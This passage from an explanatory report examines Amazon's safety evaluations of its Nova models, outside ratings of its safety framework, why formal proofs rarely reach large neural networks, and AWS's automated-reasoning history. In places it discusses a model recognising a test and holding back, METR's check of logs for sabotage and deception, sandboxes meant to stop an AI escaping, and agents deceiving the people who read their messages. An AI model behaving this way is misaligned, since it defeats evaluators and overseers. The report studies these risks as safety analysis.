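METR again agreed that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, and on information that helped it rule out a badly underpowered test. METR's review is a useful outside opinion on Amazon's evidence, but it isn't an independent test of the model.

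### How outsiders rate Amazon

The most detailed outside rating mainly covers what Amazon has promised, not whether it keeps those promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the median. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

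| Part of the policy | Amazon | Median | Best score if a company copied every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 21% | 20% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. But all twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and many of them used unmeasurable terms. Amazon's thresholds use "material uplift" and "reliably produce" where a guaranteed-safe system would need a number.

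The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doesn't grade Amazon. The institute chose nine companies, mainly based on how capable their models were and whether they were still investing in new ones. Amazon's omission therefore isn't a judgement on its safety work, but it means the company gets less outside scrutiny than its competitors.

Stanford researchers score companies on how open they are about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which scores Amazon on each indicator, gave the company credit for explaining how it acquires training data.

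### Where proof appears in the framework

Neither Nova evaluation uses formal verification or automated reasoning. In its report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for AI developers, Amazon likewise says it looks for risks using a mixture of benchmarks, expert attacks and studies with people.

The framework's appendix discusses proof at some length as part of Amazon's ordinary security, but none of the uses it describes address whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It cites the verified authorization engine and the cryptographic work, and explains that Amazon automatically rejects a change to critical code if the proofs no longer succeed. One sentence adds that AWS applies automated reasoning to generative AI to help manage hallucinations, and links to the announcement of Automated Reasoning checks.

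Proofs protect the models indirectly, by covering some of the software that controls access to their weights. That software matters because a thief who copied Nova's weights could run the model without any filters. But AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor, so the proof of isolation doesn't automatically extend to the machines that train models. Protecting weights from theft also doesn't help with Ergo, because Amazon gives its weights away.

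### What these tests can establish

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards stop it from doing so, or it is unlikely to try. Amazon mostly makes the first argument in its reports. This argument is the easiest of the three to support with tests while a model is weak, but it fails once the model can do serious harm.

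Even for a weak model, a test shows only that the testers didn't find a dangerous ability. Better instructions, extra tools or further training might bring one out. METR judged that modest changes of this kind were unlikely to alter its conclusion about Premier, which is reasonable but still a judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a capable model could recognise a test and hold back, which is harder to settle. METR looked for early signs of sabotage and deception in Premier's logs and found none, but a model good at hiding them would leave few signs.

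On the 2024 proposal's scales, the benchmarks are at level 2 for verification, and the simulations with an adversarial agent come closer to level 4. The specification is at level 1 because experts decided which questions the model should refuse. The assumptions about how an answer would lead to harm are mostly unwritten, so there is hardly any world model. These methods fall well short of a strong guarantee, and Amazon doesn't claim one in its reports.

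The obvious explanation is that Amazon had no choice. It is good at proof, but perhaps nobody could have proved anything useful about Nova.

### Why proofs rarely reach large neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it. Consider a tiny one with a single input *x* between 0 and 1 and two artificial neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

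$$y = \max(0,\; 2x - 1) + \max(0,\; 1 - 2x)$$

Suppose the output *y* must never exceed 1.5. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 1, so *y* is at most 2, which is a sound bound but too loose to prove the requirement. An exact method considers which neurons are active. If *x* is at least 0.5, the second neuron outputs zero and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. If *x* is less than 0.5, the first outputs zero and *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for every input.

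The computation needed for the exact method can grow quickly with the size of the network, because each neuron can be on or off, so *n* neurons allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. In 2017 Clark Barrett, who now also works on solvers for Amazon, and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that proved properties of networks that advised unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 of these on-off neurons, which allow up to about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, and Reluplex succeeded by ruling out most of them in bulk. The team also proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

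Later tools handled much larger networks by combining quick bounds with selective case-splitting. By 2022, the benchmarks at an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Ergo is about 8,000 times larger. The questions about the classifier were also narrow, such as whether a slight change to a picture could change its label. A language model that accepts a million tokens (short pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible prompts of that length. Most of the dangerous ones don't look like small changes to any known example.

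The second obstacle, the specification, would remain even with faster solvers. For the aircraft, engineers could write down distances, speeds and the advice they wanted. Amazon's weapons threshold depends on whether an answer would enable a non-expert to do something that public sources wouldn't. That varies with the reader's skill and equipment and with what is already on the internet. An answer that crosses the threshold today could fall below it once someone publishes the same information, so no property of the network alone can capture the threshold.

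Andrew Dickson made a general version of this argument in a 2024 post, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is really a proof about an approximate model of it. Modelling the threats that worry people most would require far more detailed knowledge of biology, machines and human behaviour than anyone can collect in the near future. He also doubts that AI will solve this problem soon, and notes that a guarantee about a physical device holds only while people keep inspecting the device for tampering.

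AI has since become much better at proofs, but Dickson's argument still holds because the necessary measurements and definitions are missing. His argument is weaker against modest goals. The proofs for the aircraft networks and the authorization engine are valuable even though they cover only a simplified picture of the physical world in which both systems operate. The value of such proofs depends on how much of the harm that simplified picture leaves out.

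### Putting the proof around the model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying a network's outputs, or the system that acts on them, instead of the network itself. AWS does this with chatbots' answers and agents' tool calls. The approach works as well for Ergo as for a much smaller model.

But how well it works does depend on the kind of harm:

| Harm | A rule that a program could check | What the rule misses |
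|---|---|---|
| An agent pays too large a refund | The amount in each call is under the limit | Several small refunds in different sessions |
| A DNA synthesizer makes a dangerous virus | The order doesn't match a list of pathogens | Pathogens missing from the list, and machines without the check |
| A model helps someone break into a network | None that separates attack from defence | Whether the person who asked will repair the flaw or exploit it |
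| A model teaches a novice to build a weapon | None for open-ended advice | The reader's skills, equipment and other sources |

In the first case, the harm happens almost at the gate, but in the last it happens months later and elsewhere, after a person has read the answer and done a lot of work. Checking the answer would require the kind of world model that Dickson thinks nobody can build.

A company could avoid the need for one by letting the model answer only when a solver had shown that the answer was harmless under some strict rule, such as that it only restates an approved document. This would make the guarantee easier to obtain, but the product would lose most of its value. Automated Reasoning checks confirmed only about 15% of correct answers even on policy documents, which suit logic fairly well. Such a rule would block nearly all of a general-purpose model's answers if it applied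 to everything people ask.

Another option is to move the check closer to the harm. A synthesizer that is built not to make certain viruses protects against every model at once, including stolen models and those from careless developers. But this only works if every manufacturer installs the check and nobody can bypass it, which Amazon can't arrange by itself.

Ergo makes a gate on Amazon's side even less useful. Herrera reports that Jeff Bezos invited companies to "fine-tune it, modify it". Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out Amazon's filters and gateway, so the only protections that come with the model are those in its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that technical safeguards for open models resist tampering only to some degree. The case for an open model's safety therefore depends heavily on showing that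 it lacks dangerous abilities, which in turn depends on tests.

The objection explains why Amazon couldn't prove Nova harmless, but it doesn't fully explain why the Nova evaluations include no proofs. Amazon relies on filters to catch dangerous prompts and answers, and it could try to prove that every request to its hosted models passes through them and that no setting or error can bypass them. This is a property of ordinary software, much like the property that a denial always overrides a permission. The proof would rule out one way for the filters to fail, though it wouldn't solve the harder problem of showing that they recognise a dangerous answer. Amazon's safety reports don't mention such a proof.

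### What "safe for public release" rests on

The three questions to ask about a proof also apply to claims made without one, such as Amazon's statements that Premier and 2.0 Lite are safe for public release. Those statements cover particular versions of the two models, together with the filters in place at the time. They don't cover what a customer's agent might do with the model's answers, and they don't apply to Ergo, a different model that people can run without the filters.

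Amazon wrote the specification, which is three thresholds in English. METR commented on a draft, and outside experts judged individual answers, but Amazon's senior leaders decide whether a model has met the standard. The public has no more say here than in AWS's access rules, although it has a much greater stake in the result. Few people would dispute the aim of keeping weapons from novices, but they might well disagree about how much help is "material", or whether a company should release a model that gives accurate answers to questions experts say it should refuse.

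The claim also assumes that the testers came close to finding the limit of each model's abilities, and that nobody outside will do much better. For a hosted model, Amazon can watch for signs that this assumption is failing and tighten its filters, as it did after the radiological finding. But Amazon can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

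## Why Amazon invested in proof and whether it was an exception

Amazon was checking its software with mathematical logic more than a decade before it announced Nova. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) traces this work to one engineer, who was unhappy with several large systems he had designed or reviewed. The systems were considered successful, but bugs kept turning up, and some types could permanently destroy customers' data. At first he didn't consider formal methods, which had a reputation for taking enormous effort to verify tiny programs. He changed his mind when a researcher used the specification language Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, an award-winning design from MIT.

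Alloy couldn't describe some of the data structures that AWS used, so he kept looking and found TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic. An engineer writes down the steps a system can take, including crashes and lost messages, and the properties that must always hold. A program called a model checker then checks every possible sequence of steps in the model.

His colleagues had no time for this until AWS was building DynamoDB, a database it launched in January 2012. The engineer who designed its protection against failures had already tested it with simulated network faults and found several bugs by writing informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten servers, found another bug, which could lose data. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. Even if only two things could happen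 at each step, there would be 2<sup>35</sup> (about 34 billion) possible sequences, so random tests would probably never hit the right one.

A model checker normally examines the design, not the code, of a system of limited size, such as one with a few servers. The result is therefore weaker than a proof about the finished program, but it took far less work. By 2015, seven Amazon teams had used TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. In AWS slides, Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) counts dozens of projects over more than ten years.

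The 2015 article says that engineers got useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn TLA+. But Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with it. AWS therefore also adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages, which is closer to how they normally think.

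### A proof group inside the security department

Byron Cook spent a decade at Microsoft Research before joining Amazon. His best-known work there was Terminator, a tool for proving that a program will eventually stop. No tool can do this for every program, but Terminator worked well enough on real ones to find device-driver bugs that could freeze a computer.

Cook told AWS in 2019 that former managers had once asked him whether 5,000 machines would help him do more proofs. They would have, but he declined because maintaining them would have been too much work. In the cloud, he could rent thousands within minutes. He had also noticed that everyone was moving to the cloud. *The Hallucination Slayer* (Pavlus, 2025), a Fast Company profile that Kognitos reposted as *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*, quotes him as asking himself, "Where's the place I could go to foment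 a revolution?"

Cook says he joined Amazon in 2014. He reported directly to Stephen Schmidt, then the chief information security officer, and Cook's new group translated AWS's security rules into logic to look for flaws. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* dates the group's public launch to 2016, when the group also held its first demonstration day for AWS's security staff. The projects shown included Tiros, the network analyser that customers now use through Reachability Analyzer.

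Some engineers were doubtful. Eric Brandwine, who worked on security for AWS, told Pavlus that Cook's picture belonged next to "mad scientist" in the dictionary. The group won people over by finding bugs, including a vulnerability in the service that guards customers' encryption keys. James Hamilton, a senior engineer, said some of the bugs had been there for years without Amazon's best experts or any attackers finding them.

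AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) put the group at more than 20 people. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a headcount since, but the group has clearly grown. The 2025 paper on the authorization engine alone has 38 authors, although some may have worked elsewhere in AWS. Cook estimates that he has assembled the largest group of automated reasoning experts in the technology industry.

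The group includes several people who built the tools it depends on. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, John Harrison developed HOL Light, and Rustan Leino created Dafny. According to *Automated reasoning at Amazon*, Marijn Heule, a leading researcher on solvers, approached Cook after a talk and said he wanted a job. He now works at both Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University. Amazon needed such people partly because they were scarce. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Cook listed the very small pool of experts as a limit on how many teams could take up the work.

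The work has also spread through the company. Daniel Kröning's team verifies hardware at Annapurna, which designs Amazon's chips. A team in AWS Security has built a tool that tracks where data flows across all of Amazon's accounts. Cook now reports to Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president in charge of AI agents, and the group's name in a job advertisement, Amazon's *Applied Scientist, Agentic Automated Reasoning Group* (2026), reflects the change. The move suggests that Amazon, which first used proof to protect its cloud, now also sees it as a way to sell AI.

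### What customers wanted from proofs

Banks and other closely regulated companies gave the group its first strong commercial argument. Pavlus names Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Bridgewater among the customers who found AWS's promise of "provable security" compelling. According to AdaCore, Cook said in 2018 that some customers had moved to AWS because of these guarantees, and he called proof "an accelerator for adoption". At Columbia University in April 2026, he said the work "has added many zeros to the checks that companies are paying to AWS" (Young, 2026, *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*).

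These customers also have to satisfy auditors. AWS requires all stored data to be encrypted, and it uses verification tools to show that its code meets this requirement. Cook said in SiliconANGLE's *AWS leverages automated reasoning as its ‘secret weapon’ to enhance cloud security* (2019) that the proof fits in a file, which an auditor can check with a simple open-source program.

Engineers still have to define the rule precisely. In *The Great Security Update*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cook asked whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data that circulates endlessly through a network without reaching a disk counts as stored. But regulation gives engineers a first draft of the specification, while a company without such rules would have to write one from scratch. This is probably another reason why regulated industries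 started using proof early.

One proof could also create demand for the next. According to Cook, the group first gave customers tools to analyse their access policies. Customers then asked how they could know that AWS interpreted the policies the same way, so AWS verified the program that enforces them.

The size of AWS makes this work unusually good value. Cook said in 2019 that a very small team could verify one piece of AWS, such as its cryptography, and make much of the world more secure. To take an invented example, a proof that takes 30 person-years at $300,000 each costs $9 million. That is $9 per customer for a company with a million customers, but $90,000 per customer for a company with a hundred. A cloud provider may therefore find a proof worthwhile when a smaller software company doesn't.

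AWS also wanted to change critical code more quickly. Brooker and Desai describe Aurora, a database whose servers exchange messages before they save a transaction permanently. By modelling this procedure in P and TLA+, engineers found a way to cut it from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any of its safety properties. They write that "excellent returns" have accelerated AWS's investment in such methods.

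Almost all of this evidence comes from Amazon employees with an interest in promoting the work. They don't say how much extra revenue the proofs brought in, and customers who valued the proofs might have chosen AWS anyway. But Amazon kept paying for the work for a decade, which is hard to explain if nobody there thought it was profitable. Cook told Werner Vogels, "The customers ask us to do this work, and thus it gets funded". He added that this hadn't been true at his previous employers.

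### The limits of customer demand

But customers don't always want more safety. Cook said on the podcast that a company he once worked for ran device drivers separately from the core of its operating system, so that a faulty driver would do less damage. This slowed some games, so the company moved the drivers into the core and lost the protection. He also thinks people use safety technology to take more risks, just as they drive faster in safer cars.

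Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who appeared on the podcast with Cook, said that replacing insecure software depended more on motivation than on technology. She wanted public benchmarks that would make AI companies compete to write secure code. Cook expected the market to drive the change, as proof tools became cheaper and customers decided how much security was worth to them.

The market argument is convincing for a bank that wants to protect its own data, but much weaker for harms to people who buy nothing from Amazon. A customer who wants help with biology has little reason to pay for a guarantee that the same model won't help someone else build a weapon. So even if such a guarantee were possible, the market that funded AWS's proofs might not have funded it.

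### Why AWS began to sell trust

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AWS's customers began asking about the correctness of chatbots, and later of agents. Cook and his colleagues built a prototype of Automated Reasoning checks in the summer of 2023. Nadia Labai, who worked on it with him, told Pavlus that senior leaders "went nuts for it".

Language models had also greatly reduced the work needed to apply the old methods. An AWS employee named Miller said in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* that deploying automated reasoning once took an "army" of specialists at least a year, but now takes minutes. That estimate is too optimistic if it includes checking the rules, since people needed several hours to correct the rules for one airline's refund policy. Even so, the method now required little enough work that AWS could sell it to companies that employed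 no logicians.

By 2026 AWS was describing trust as the main obstacle to selling agents. Cook told Vogels that a lack of trust often stops companies from putting AI into service. Mzekandaba reports that Garman made the same point when he launched Greenlight, saying that trust comes down to whether "you confidently sign-off on allowing your agents to do complex work". Sivasubramanian told Pavlus that AI agents could become Amazon's "next multibillion-dollar business", and that automated reasoning would be key to getting large companies to adopt them.

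AWS had reason to worry about these sales. The research firm Gartner had predicted that companies would abandon more than 40% of their agent projects within two years because of inadequate risk controls. In *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), Shawn Bice, a vice president at AWS, gives the example of an airline that rebooks 100,000 passengers a day and could strand 1,000 of them if 1% of the rebookings went wrong. Bice said that Greenlight had recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded, and had proved that the rule holds.

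That proof must be narrower than it sounds, because no program can guarantee a seat when every flight is full. It may show, for example, that the agent can't cancel a booking without first making another or passing the case to a person. That would be useful, but a passenger could still be stranded overnight.

Garman and Cook also describe the strength of a proof differently. Garman told the audience at re:Invent that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". But a language model drafts Greenlight's rules, and it can misinterpret the documents it reads. Cook was more careful on the podcast, saying that every proof rests on assumptions and that "you're only ever raising assurance."

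Amazon sometimes calls this work AI safety. Sivasubramanian described Automated Reasoning checks as "a new milestone in AI safety", and the group's ten-year history says that automated reasoning offers a path to AI that is "provably safe and reliable". An Amazon job advertisement lists AI safety as an application of the work, alongside drone safety and cloud infrastructure. In most of these statements, a safe AI system is one that gives correct answers and obeys its owner's rules. The reasons Cook and Garman give for the investment are overwhelmingly about customers, so fear of very powerful AI probably played little part in the original decision. Some of the same tools could still help to contain such an AI.

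### Links with guaranteed-safe AI

Clark Barrett is the closest personal link between Amazon's automated reasoning group and guaranteed-safe AI. He co-wrote the 2024 proposal with sixteen others and helps lead cvc5, the solver behind many of AWS's products. At a conference in Oxford in July 2018, he heard Cook describe how Amazon used an earlier version of the solver. Barrett had worked on it for almost 20 years, and he told Amazon Science that he was "kind of stunned".

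Amazon then gave small grants to his laboratory at Stanford, followed by larger sums that helped pay for cvc5. In 2023, before the proposal appeared, he became an Amazon Scholar, a professor who also works for the company. Several of the students and young researchers on the project have since joined Amazon. But Amazon's money supported a general-purpose solver, and these ties don't show that the company paid for the proposal or endorsed it.

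When Fisher and Cook recorded their podcast, she was due to start in February 2026 as chief executive of ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI. Both also have ties to DARPA, the American defence research agency. Fisher led its work on hack-resistant vehicles, and *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* (Nihill, 2026) describes Cook as a part-time programme manager there.

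The DARPA project shows what her field can offer AI safety. Professional attackers first took about six weeks to break into an unmodified Boeing military helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software on seL4, the verified operating-system core, which kept the camera separate from the flight controls. DARPA let the attackers run any code in the camera's section and try to crash the helicopter while two test pilots were on board. They could only crash the camera software, which the system restarted. The pilots didn't notice any difference from the ordinary version.

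The podcast's host asked whether similar methods could stop an AI from hacking its way out of a confined system. Fisher thought they would help. Cook, who had just come from a meeting on the subject, said that using virtualization, sandboxes and policies to control AI was "kind of where we're pushing right now". Strands Box, AWS's sandbox for agents, runs each agent inside a small virtual machine called Firecracker. According to Brooker and Desai, engineers used Kani to prove key properties of the code that connects a Firecracker machine to devices such as disks and network cards. They call that code a critical security boundary because it handles the most complex interaction between the untrusted machine and its host.

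This is much closer to guaranteed-safe AI than checking a chatbot's answers about parental leave. ARIA also funds research on containing agents. But a sandbox protects only against actions that break out of it, so an agent allowed to send email can still deceive the person who reads the message.

AWS's own experts have recognised the larger difficulty, which is the need for a model of the world. When the company introduced Automated Reasoning checks, Rungta said it was hard to know how a customer's rules would interact with their environment. "You don't have the rules of the entire world," she told AIwire (*Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems*, 2024).

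Amazon and the guaranteed-safe AI researchers share people, tools and a view of what proofs need. Formal verification is a small field, so some overlap is likely even without cooperation. Jeannette Wing, another co-author of the proposal, was a senior executive at Microsoft Research until 2017, but that does not mean Microsoft adopted the proposal.

### Whether Amazon is a frontier developer

Amazon is a less striking exception because it neither led the race to build powerful AI nor chose proof as the way to make such AI safe.

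Amazon has some claim to be a frontier developer. It trains large general-purpose models and accepted the same commitments in Seoul as the leading laboratories. By the end of 2024, it had also agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. But its own AI chief has said that its models haven't been at the frontier, and much of its AI business is selling other companies' models. Faye reports that AWS will soon offer Anthropic's Claude models on AI systems that it installs in customers' own data centres.

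AWS sells models from many companies and can't redesign most of them, which may help explain why it checks what goes in and out of a model. A rule about refunds works with any of these models, whereas a proof about the inside of Nova would help only customers who use Nova. This is an inference, but it fits the products AWS chose to build.

Amazon applies automated reasoning to some of its own AI. Pavlus reports that its shopping assistant, Rufus, uses it to keep answers accurate, its warehouse robots use it to coordinate their movements, and Nova uses it to improve its "chain of thought", the steps a model writes out before it answers. Pavlus doesn't explain how, and Amazon's published safety tests of Nova don't rely on it.

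### Whether Amazon was alone

Much of what Amazon used came from Microsoft. Z3, Dafny, Lean and P all began at Microsoft Research, and several people who later built AWS's proof tools started their careers there. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, worked there when AWS's engineers started using it. Microsoft has also used verified code in Hyper-V, the hypervisor behind its cloud, and in April 2026 it released its Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces rules on agents from the outside. Neither company was the first to use proof commercially. Pavlus recounts that chip makers adopted it widely after a flaw in its Pentium processor cost Intel half a billion dollars in 1994, and that the French government used it to verify the software of a driverless Paris Métro line in 1998. More recently, Cook has named DeepSeek and Google DeepMind among the model builders that combine neural networks with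 logic.

Amazon contributed by turning methods that others had largely invented into products for ordinary customers. Someone who switches on S3 Block Public Access uses an SMT solver without knowing it exists. Cook's remark about his previous employers suggests why Amazon went further than they did. A research laboratory can build an excellent proof tool without anyone paying for the result, while AWS had customers who asked for guarantees and a cloud business that could spread the cost across all of them. This evidence suggests that Amazon was unusual in how widely it sold proof, though others also believed that proof could make software safer.
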